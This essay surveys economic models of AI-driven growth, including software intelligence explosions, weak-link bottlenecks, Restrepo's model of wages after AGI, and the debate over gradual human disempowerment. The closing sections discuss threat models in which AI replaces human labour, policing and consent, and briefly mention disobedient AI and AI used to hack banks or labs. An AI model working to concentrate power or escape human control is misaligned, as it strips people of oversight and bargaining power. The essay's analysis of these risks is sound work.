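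Chan and colleagues give a more useful figure, the time until progress is ten times faster. They use the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which is equivalent to a return of about 1.4, and assume that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly a year and a half, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

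That calculation has no limit on computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a simulation, described in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that holds this computing power constant and assumes that software has supplied half of recent AI progress. They estimate a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year. The condition for explosive growth includes only the returns, but the simulation's result also depends on how much full automation speeds up research at the start and how much room software has left to improve.

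An economy below or exactly at the boundary can still grow quickly. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could make more machines, while automating research alone might not. Yet full automation of production by itself brings the sum in the condition only to 1, which is exactly at the boundary.

### What happens without weak links

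The model combines tasks using a Cobb–Douglas function, which means that σ is exactly 1 and more of one task can always make up for less of another. If AI does 13% of the tasks in a research field, a thousand times as much AI labour raises research effort about 2.5 times (1,000^0.13), and a million times as much raises it six times. Research effort can grow without limit as AI labour increases, even though people still do the other 87% of the tasks at their old pace.

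If σ is instead 0.5, every task is essential. With the same task weights, unlimited AI labour in 13% of tasks could raise research effort by at most 15% (1 ÷ 0.87), far too little for an explosion. The 13% threshold therefore assumes that slow tasks never hold back fast ones. Davidson and colleagues say such bottlenecks are important, but argue that AI could take over new tasks fast enough to offset them.

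Computing power for experiments could also become a bottleneck. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a fairly mild case, in which σ between research labour and compute is about 0.83. If a company then had an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers but no additional chips, its software would improve at most about 30 times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about 12 days.

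### What "infinite" output means

As with Good's machine, the infinite value only means that growth speeds up until something outside the equations stops it. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a model may still fit well over a very large range before then. A model that is accurate while output rises a thousandfold describes something extraordinary, even if it fails before output rises a millionfold.

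Ord also shows that infinity is harder to reach than these equations suggest. They assume that every improvement immediately helps with the next one, but a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can improve its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it stays above some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can reach infinity by that date only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

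Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, they have made only five after nearly four years, and computers are 32 times as fast. From then on, speed doubles every month and grows about 4,000-fold a year, which is steady exponential growth with no singularity.

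Large training runs can currently take three months or more. Companies can improve a model between runs, and better software could shorten the runs, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that the whole loop can shrink to almost nothing. Growth is more likely to speed up as machines take over research, settle at a much faster steady rate, and then slow as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling might be set by the best possible silicon chip, a shortage of training data, or the energy of a single star, and some of these limits are much further away than others.

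Some measures of ability could go to infinity without breaking any physical law. If an AI never makes a mistake on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes is infinite, but its reliability is just 100%. Infinite economic output is harder to reconcile with physical limits, because much of what an economy produces takes energy, land and materials. AI might find ways to use less of them, but a house would still need some land.

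## A growth model in which the slowest tasks hold back the rest

In Davidson and colleagues' model, enough AI labour can make up for slow human work, but Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford assume that it can't. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), every task is essential, so output stays finite even with unlimited AI labour in some tasks. Jones and Tonetti use this assumption to explain American growth since 1950, then run the model forward. Growth speeds up in their model too, and in one version it explodes, but not until around 2060.

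The usual example of a weak link is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals turned brittle in the cold, however well its other parts worked. Conversable Economist quotes this example from Jones's 2026 essay.

### A chain of twenty links

In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Jones describes a chain of 20 links. If 17 of them become infinitely strong, the other three still limit how much the chain can hold.

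In a factory or a laboratory, a weak link usually slows the work without stopping it, and σ determines by how much. Suppose a product takes 20 equally important tasks, and workers do one unit of each. If σ is 0.5, then

output = 1 ÷ (the average of 1/y across the 20 tasks),

where y is the amount done of each task. At first every y is 1, so output is 1. Now let machines do 17 of the tasks infinitely well. For those tasks 1/y is zero, so the average falls to 3/20 and output rises to 20/3, or about 6.7. For any σ below 1, the formula is

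output = (20/3)^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if the freed workers move to the last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit) | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 296 | about 2,000 |

The middle column holds inputs fixed, and its results depend heavily on σ, a little-known parameter. When σ is 0.25, seventeen perfect links less than double output, and as σ approaches zero, the gain disappears. When σ is 0.75, they multiply output by almost 300.

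In the right-hand column, the people who used to do the 17 tasks help with the other three. Holding inputs fixed overstates how much the slowest tasks would hold back the rest in practice, because companies seldom pay workers to stay idle after a machine takes over their tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's best-known illustrations also hold inputs fixed. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If AI did all of software's current work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by under 1% with σ at 0.3. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in that third raises GDP by only about 19%. If the freed office workers all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would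 still give a gain of only about 48%.

### Why Jones and Tonetti think σ is low

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily companies replace workers with equipment. One survey of those studies finds an average of 0.3, and two recent papers give values between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures also reflect companies' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on σ.

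Their other evidence comes from computing. A computer chip now has tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, companies would have bought so much of it that computers earned a growing share of national income. That share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so plentiful that an extra unit was worth very little, while the scarce tasks around it kept their value. Jones guesses in the interview that the extra computing power has made an economist perhaps twice as productive.

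### When a task passes from people to machines

In the model, either people or machines can do any task, and a company uses whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and sorts 300 parcels in that time, so each parcel costs 10 cents. A sorting machine rents for $15 an hour. If it sorts 100 parcels an hour, each costs 15 cents, and the company keeps the worker. At 150 parcels an hour the costs are equal, and once a better machine sorts more than that for the same rent, the company switches.

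Switching from a worker to a machine saves nothing at first, but savings grow over time because machines improve faster than people do. If the machine's productivity relative to a worker's grows by 3.6% a year, and wages and machine rents stay the same, after 20 years the machine will sort a parcel for about half the cost of a worker doing it.

One of Jones and Tonetti's answers to how much growth comes from automation is zero, if "automation" means only the moment when a task switches from people to machines. They compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies. Google's arrival hardly mattered if you count only its first year, but it mattered enormously if you include everything Google did later.

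The model also assumes that the next tasks to be automated are, on average, those that use the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines. Humans evolved over millions of years to walk and see, but not to do long division, so a calculator was much easier to build than a robot that can fold laundry.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

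Productivity growth in US private business averaged 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti split it up like this:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and all other causes, is at most −0.1% a year. The machines' lead, which is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Capital's share averaged 0.35, so growth comes to −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. On this account, people have hardly improved at the tasks they still do, and nearly all the growth came from machines.

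Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. At least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did, and so cheap that they earned almost none of the economy's income. Capital's share of income actually rose to 42%, because machines kept taking over new tasks, where improvement still mattered.

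If automation had stopped advancing in 1987, carmaking would have lost 57% of its later productivity growth, and retail and software about half. Agriculture would have lost only 28% if its automation had stopped advancing in 1950. These figures are lower limits on the losses.

### Asking ChatGPT what had been automated

Official statistics cover output, wages and equipment but do not record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but instead used Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports.

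They first asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in an industry. Each had to be a task that a person could do and that the industry needed both in 1950 and today. They then asked how far each task had been automated at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

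The method is rough. The printed instructions for the car industry tell the model to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. A language model's estimates for car plants in 1957 may also reflect what people wrote about automation more than what happened on the shop floor. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key weak link in their results and warned that the numbers would change, which they did. In that draft, freezing automation removed essentially all growth, and the machines' lead was at least five points.

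The March version tests how much this matters. If the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT reported, the lower limit on the machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. Improvement in people, or some other cause, could then account for nearly all productivity growth, and the paper gives no figure for the growth lost in that case. The 87% depends on σ as well as on ChatGPT's automation rate. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell after 1950. The broader idea that machines drive growth by spreading to new tasks is plausible even without ChatGPT's estimate.

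### Two forecasts

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop like Davidson and colleagues'. Output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output again. In their model, ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is just 13% above the path it would have followed at a constant 2%. (Those two figures don't quite fit together. To be 13% ahead by 2060, growth would have to pass 2.5% nearer to 2060.)

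If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Growth becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve in the model. Jones and Tonetti suggest such tasks might include calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, or running a kindergarten class.

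In the cautious forecast, nobody could tell for about 75 years whether machines would eventually do every task or only almost every task. If they do every task, the explosion is about two centuries away, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February.

As in the previous model, a single number measures the strength of the loop, and growth explodes if it is above 1. The number is 0.95 when AI follows past patterns and 2.06 when the economy behaves like the computer industry. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reached infinity within six years when this number was only 1.33. Jones and Tonetti's fast case has a stronger loop but takes about 40 years, because people still have to finish the tasks that machines can't yet do. The two models disagree much more about when growth explodes than about whether it can.

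Neither date deserves much confidence. The fast case starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy isn't on that path yet. The forecasts also changed between drafts. In January, growth reached at least 5% within 75 years in every scenario. In May, Jones presented new runs in which growth in the fast case reaches 13%. According to Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author heard Jones speak, it reaches that rate by 2040.

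AI's dangers could arrive quickly even if growth is slow. Balsinde's summary suggests that weak links may give humanity time to deal with existential risks as well as inequality, but by June Jones had become more worried. Strengthening a chain requires improving every weak link, while breaking just one is enough to ruin it. For example, Jones says someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

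### Will AI behave like earlier machines?

Jones and Tonetti estimate σ and the automation rate from tractors, assembly robots and office computers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Its basic parts would have been familiar ten years ago, and it has no way to include what people have learned about AI in the last few years. Coey doubts that even the equation for producing ideas will stay the same, because AI can help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

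That is a fair complaint about the forecasts, but not about the history. A machine that learns new tasks from examples may spread through the economy much faster than one that engineers have to design for each task. Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and expects robots with roughly human abilities around 2030. On this view, growth would then reach at least 30% a year by 2040, and energy and other physical limits would become the new weak links.

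This forecast is weakest on robots, because it extends METR's trend in time horizons, which comes largely from software tasks, to physical work. Jones answers such hopes by pointing to self-driving cars, which have been in development for more than 20 years since the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race. Robots have worked in car plants for decades, but people still thread the wiring through the car's body.

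Critics can also question the assumption that people improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% a year "via introspection", by asking, for example, how much better a graduate today is at inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950. The comparison is odd, because hardly anyone works without a computer. Coey suggests that people and AI may do the bottleneck tasks together, so that better AI also makes the person more productive. A defender of the model could split such a task into one part for machines and one for the person. It would then matter how much human work remains in the task, and AI may be reducing that amount every year.

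Jones's favourite example of a human weak link is deciding what hypothesis to test. Claude Opus 5.5's results in the TasteVal study suggest that this task already depends less on people than it did, though it still needed them to set the goals.

### Redesigning the chain

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks never changes. Farmers always have to till the soil, whether by hand, with an ox or with a tractor that steers by satellite. But companies sometimes eliminate a task instead of automating it. Digital cameras, for example, made it unnecessary to develop photographs in a darkroom.

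In the 20-link example, dropping a task has the same effect as doing it infinitely well. If a company redesigned its process to need only one of the last three human tasks, output would rise to 20 instead of 6.7 when σ is 0.5.

Inventors also have a reason to work on the tasks that hold back the rest, as Coey notes, whereas new ideas in the model improve machines at every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way this could work. When every task is essential, companies assign more of their machines to the tasks for which they have the least data. Using machines on those tasks produces the missing data, and automation keeps spreading.

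But redesign takes time. Gwern.net's *'tech economics' directory* argues that companies have built their processes around human workers and have to rethink them before automation pays. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s often just put one large motor where the steam engine had been. Most of the benefit came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly predicts that new ideas will keep running into barriers when people try to use them. AI might design a new process in an afternoon, but a company would still have to persuade its staff, suppliers and regulators to accept it. The possibility of redesign is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's weak links are permanent, but not to expect them to vanish within five years.

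### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues answer that growth can still explode if machines take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti's own equations show what "fast enough" means. If labour's share of income is steady and other causes of growth are small, then

growth of income per person ≈ people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ).

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. When it rises, people concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of each one done. The table uses σ = 0.3 and assumes people improve by 0.5% a year.

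| Automation rate | Time for the remaining human tasks to halve | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4% (about the computer industry's rate) | 17 years | 6.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 29% |

So a low σ doesn't rule out very fast growth. For growth to reach about 30% a year, machines would have to take over half of the remaining human tasks every three and a half years, even when only the hardest were left. That is about 12 times the pace since 1950. Automation has probably moved that fast in some kinds of programming, but not across a whole economy.

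Davidson and colleagues are right that fast enough automation keeps weak links from holding back growth, but their six-year simulation leaves weak links out, so it doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. Automation also doesn't remove another bottleneck, the limit on how far research can be divided among researchers working in parallel. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because it would require research to be divisible without limit.

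### The American economy in 2026

So far, AI has affected measured output mostly through spending on buildings and equipment. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without data centres and information-processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). This made AI sound responsible for nearly all US growth.

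Such calculations exaggerate AI's contribution unless they subtract imports. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a server from Taiwan, statisticians add the purchase as investment and subtract it as an import. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains that the boom relies heavily on chips, servers and networking equipment from abroad, which means that imports offset much of the spending.

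Investment figures also don't measure what AI does for the people who use it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever switches it on. Jones and Tonetti's model concerns productivity, and the evidence that AI has raised it is thin. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for growth in equipment and for companies working their staff and machines harder, and on that measure productivity grew by just 0.07%.

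These numbers come too early to decide between the models, though a sceptic might take them as support for weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's cautious forecast, income is only 3% above trend in 2040, so the effect in 2026 would be too small to see. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the explosion starts only once AI does all software research, and no company has reached that point. The figures do show that very capable AI can exist for a while without much effect on the rest of the economy, as computers did for years.

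### What would tell the models apart

The most useful evidence would be a yearly measurement of the automation rate, based on observing work rather than asking ChatGPT about each decade. If machines keep taking over about 2% of the remaining human tasks a year, Jones and Tonetti's cautious forecast looks right. If the rate rises above 10% and stays there as the tasks get harder, the slowest tasks will not hold growth back for long. A survey would have to count whole tasks that no longer need a person, since everyone in an office may use AI without any task being fully automated.

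Tracking the share of income going to computers would also help test the model. That share fell after 2000 as computing became plentiful, which is Jones and Tonetti's most direct evidence for a low σ. If it rises for years while computing keeps getting cheaper, either σ is higher than they think or machines are spreading quickly into new tasks, and both would favour faster growth. The current building boom doesn't settle this, because companies may be spending in expectation of income that never arrives. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would raise growth and reduce labour's share of income together, so a fall in labour's share without faster growth would be weak evidence for explosive growth.

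Data on research itself could provide an earlier test than national statistics. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University and not the Jones who wrote with Tonetti, proposes measuring three things in each field: the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. An AI company could learn a lot about the bottlenecks by giving some teams ten times as many agents but no extra chips for experiments. If those teams progressed nearly as fast as teams that got more of both, Davidson and colleagues' assumption that AI labour can make up for what is scarce would look much safer. If the extra agents hardly sped them up, Jones and Tonetti's assumption would look much safer instead.

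Evidence from national growth rates will take longer to arrive, but not 75 years if the fast forecasts are right. Suppose a company fully automates its software research, AI takes over 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and the economy is still growing at 2% a year six years later. Then the six-year simulation is wrong, and weak links are the first explanation to check. If growth passes 6% a year around 2030, the cautious forecast is wrong.

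## A model of an economy that no longer needs human work

Jones and Tonetti expect people to matter for as long as there is some necessary task that machines cannot do. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) supposes that one day no such task will remain, and works out what people would then earn. His result bears on a common objection to automated invention, that it would displace people. Those who raise it fear that people would lose income and influence, since governments and companies have less reason to listen to people whose work they don't need.

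### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if output can't keep growing unless people or machines do more and more of it, or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, policing, science and decision-making. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can grow forever while the amount and price of that work stay within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges, and academic economics. People might miss novels if fewer were written, for example, but the economy would keep growing. These lists are illustrative, and a change in tastes could move an item from one to the other.

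The model makes two assumptions about compute. The first is that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a way of doing every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, though that amount could be so large that nobody would pay for it. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as well. For a therapist's work, enough compute is supposed to make up for the missing human touch by giving each patient a tireless expert at any hour. The second assumption is that compute grows without limit. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10^15 operations a second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 now, and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54.

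The main results follow in four steps:

1. Machines take over all bottleneck work. Suppose machines generate electricity but only people run the grid. Compute keeps growing and the number of people does not, so grid controllers become scarcer and dearer. Eventually copying their work with compute is cheaper, however much compute it takes.
2. Growth then follows compute. Once compute can do every bottleneck task, no scarce human skill holds output back, and in the long run doubling compute doubles output.
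3. Wages settle at the cost of the compute that would replicate the work. A worker saves an employer that much compute, so no employer pays more, and competition between employers stops them paying less.
4. Labour's share of income tends to zero, because the compute that people save stays the same while the total keeps growing.

People who can do several tasks end up doing the one that would take the most compute to automate. A nurse might stop filling in forms and spend the whole day calming frightened patients. Workers in supplementary jobs that are still done only by people earn less than it would cost to automate those jobs, since otherwise someone would automate them.

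### A hundred workers and a growing stock of compute

Imagine an economy with 100 workers. Copying one worker takes 2 units of compute, and each unit produces goods worth $20,000 a year. Each worker therefore earns $40,000, and together the workers are worth 200 units of compute:

output = $20,000 × (units of compute + 200).

| Units of compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
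| 200 | $8 million | $4 million | 50% |
| 2,000 | $44 million | $4 million | 9% |
| 20,000 | $404 million | $4 million | 1% |
| 200,000 | $4,004 million | $4 million | 0.1% |

Nobody's wage falls from one row to the next, but all the extra income goes to the owners of the compute. If the 100 workers own equal shares of the compute, each has $440,000 a year in the second row. If five of them own all of it, the other 95 still have $40,000.

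Better software doesn't have to lower wages either. If programmers halve the compute needed for every job, each unit of compute produces twice as much, so a worker who saves one unit instead of two still earns $40,000. A worker's wage falls only if the compute needed for their job falls faster than the compute needed for other jobs.

If AGI already existed, labour's share could fall like this in about eight to 16 years. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could do the work of about 10 million people. Matching the world's eight billion people would require 800 times as much computing power, or about eight years of growth at the recent pace. Restrepo allows for a brain that performs up to 10^18 operations a second, a thousand times more than Trammell and Korinek assume, which would double the wait to 16 years.

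### Why wages need not fall below their old level

Restrepo's argument relies on an imaginary town. Suppose each of the 100 workers produced $30,000 a year before AGI. After AGI arrives, some of them could set up a town that bans AI, work as before and still produce $30,000 each. If wages outside had dropped to $25,000, the rest of the economy would lose $25,000 of output for each worker who moved to the town, but the town would gain $30,000. In a competitive economy, workers would make that move, so average wages can't stay below $30,000.

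This guarantee covers only average pay, so a radiologist's pay could collapse while a gardener's doubled. The town also has no computers, so the argument shows only that average pay wouldn't fall below what people could earn without them. In their *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that workers today already benefit from partial automation, and that moving to full automation might leave them worse off. They cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

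Another difficulty is that the town needs fields and electricity, and a data centre could outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, which would help workers who own land but not those who rent.

So far, a falling labour share has not meant falling pay. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* estimates that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, labour's share is above the level at which wages would be highest, so further automation should raise wages while reducing the share. American hourly wages have risen only 3% since the end of 2019, after inflation, while profits have risen 50%, according to figures quoted in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

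The route to AGI also affects who gains. If compute is scarce, companies automate each job only when they can spare the chips, and wages adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful and software is the bottleneck, a new program can take over a job as soon as it works. In that case, people whose work machines can't yet do earn a premium until the last of their tasks is automated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees such a premium in the pay of data-centre construction workers, who earn about 32% more than those on other sites.

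Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two routes, with chips limiting the automation of some jobs and software limiting others. People can also keep doing a job long after a machine could do it. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which found that in many cases employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

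### Automated science without an explosion

Restrepo also lets machines do research. The equation is the idea production function with compute in place of some or all of the researchers, and in the long run it gives

growth of technology = growth of compute ÷ β

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β).

With β at 3.1 and compute growing 20% a year, technology grows 6.5% a year and output 26%. Output grows faster than compute because better technology makes every unit of compute more productive, so an efficient economy would split its compute between research and production. If people discount the future at 2% a year and value each 1% rise in consumption equally, then under Restrepo's formula research would get about 23% of compute in this example, and a larger share at first.

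Growth of 26% would be extraordinary, but it is steady, and Restrepo stresses that no singularity follows. This is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' results, because Restrepo fixes the growth rate of compute in advance, whereas their model lets it speed up. With that rate fixed, Restrepo's model can show that automated science need not cause an explosion, but not how likely one is.

Thompson and colleagues think the growth of compute most needs explaining, and they worry it could slow. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Much of the growth in computing for AI has come from companies spending more on chips, which they can't do indefinitely unless the chips earn enough to cover their cost. If compute stopped growing, output in the example would too, and labour would keep whatever share it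 still had.

### Things people want from other people

The discussants also question whether compute could replace everyone. People wouldn't watch robots play tennis for the same reasons they watch Wimbledon, because spectators pay partly to see humans struggle. Thompson and colleagues don't think this invalidates the model, since the economy could keep growing without automated athletes as long as machines could do enough of the other work.

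It matters more for labour's share. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output, and the same equation covers both what people produce and how much they value it. But as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment, and some of it on things that are valuable because others can't have them. If most extra income went on live concerts and human teachers, wages in those jobs could rise along with the economy, and labour's share might never reach zero. Restrepo excludes this by assuming that compute can always make up for a missing human, which seems reasonable for medical diagnosis but less so for singing at a wedding.

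Some people also want the work itself. Restrepo ends by writing that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Work has given people evidence that others are better off because of them. Restrepo mentions a universal income as one way to share the gains, but it would not replace that evidence.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

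Being needed also gives people bargaining power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that losing this power could lead to catastrophe even without an AI uprising. Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). In their account, governments and companies treat people tolerably partly because of votes and consumer choice, and partly because they can't function without people. As AI replaces human work, governments and companies stop needing people, and votes and consumer choice lose influence. Companies and states that rely on machines outcompete those that don't. Economic, cultural and political losses then reinforce one another until people can't reverse them.

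The argument depends on three things that institutions now need from people: work, taxes and consent.

The leverage people get from their work could weaken quickly as compute grows. In the invented economy, a strike by all 100 workers would halve output if 200 units of compute were in use, but would cut it by only 0.1% if 200,000 were. In this example, the share of output that a general strike can stop equals labour's share of income.

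Marginal Revolution argues that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against an organised society, yet societies seldom exploit such people because the powerful rarely manage to collude. It adds that there is no reason to expect American and Chinese AIs to collude either. This is a good reply to fears of a conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues describe competitors who each cut their own costs, which requires no collusion. The individual's safety today may also depend on judges, police officers and neighbours, all of them humans whose work is still needed.

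Governments that depend on taxes on wages have an interest in productive citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, compares a future of automated work with states that depend on oil revenue. It claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. The comparison is stronger evidence that rulers with their own income can ignore voters than that they let people starve. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

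Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate the size of the tax problem for the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12%. If public services keep up with demand, the deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of GDP, because income moves from wages to profits. But tax revenue still rises, and public services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit. If governments held services constant, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 points. A deficit increase of this size is manageable, and a government could avoid it by taxing capital more.

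A government that taxes capital would need the goodwill of data centre owners more than that of nurses and electricians, and owners can move abroad. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners own the new machines, budgets come under pressure even when services don't grow. *Position* therefore proposes that governments introduce AI taxes before they lose the incentive to care.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. As a source of power, votes have an advantage over work and taxes because the law gives people votes whether or not they are productive.

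But a vote counts only if officials and police carry out the result. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Restrepo lists policing and national security among the likely bottlenecks, so in that model machines would eventually do both. Whoever controls machines that always carry out orders needs far less consent. This link may last the longest of the three, but it would be the hardest to repair once broken.

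### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the growth model with the 13% threshold, argues in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that someone must own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, people can tax them. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run leading states and AI companies would lose control of systems that obey them. He thinks it much more likely that those few would hold most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power while AI remains obedient is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by disobedient AI.

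David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership would protect even the owners. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he mentions monarchs who in theory owned everything but became figureheads. A small group of people who produced and decided nothing might likewise find that nobody respected their property rights, though he says this is far from certain. The history of kings only partly supports this. Charles I of England lost his power and was executed after a civil war, so the loss was neither gradual nor hard to notice.

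Davidson's objection is therefore convincing as a forecast about the powerful, but it gives everyone else little reassurance. If it is right, the five owners in the invented economy are protected, but the other 95 people are not.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on behalf of the 95 that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People who see their position getting worse form movements, go on strike and change governments, sometimes before the thing they fear has happened. The 2026 proposals to slow automated AI research fit this description. Jedlička is right that an unopposed slide into powerlessness is implausible, but opposition doesn't always win, and strikes work best while employers still need the strikers.

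### Crawford's case that people move up

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, expects AI to give people more control over their lives. He notes in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* that a labourer's muscles produce about 100 watts, while Americans use about 10,000 watts each, as if everyone had 100 servants working day and night. He thinks AI could also give each person 100 assistants for mental work. Extrapolating from the growth in Nvidia's chips, he estimates that the United States would have enough computing power for this by about 2037.

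People would then move up a level. A programmer would lead a team of virtual programmers, and a scientist would run a laboratory of virtual scientists. Once AI could do those jobs, more people could be chief executives, because managing staff who never quit or quarrel takes less skill. Once AI could run companies too, people would act as a board of directors for the whole economy, setting goals and judging whether AI had met them.

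The lower rungs of this ladder already exist. OpenAI's researchers each supervise several agents, and some mathematicians now direct searches for proofs that they don't fully understand. In an essay about writing software with AI, Crawford (2026) describes running three or four agents at once and being fully occupied reviewing their work and deciding what to do next. Crawford attributes this ability to almost twenty years in the technology industry, and expects teams of agents to take over most of the supervising within a year or so. If each rung lasts only a year or two, most people will never get the experience they need for the next.

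That leaves the board of directors. A real board has power because shareholders chose it and it can dismiss managers. Most of humanity owns very little of the AI industry. Lichtenberg cites Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, as saying that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets. Unless ownership spreads or governments tax it heavily, most people will have no seat on Crawford's board.

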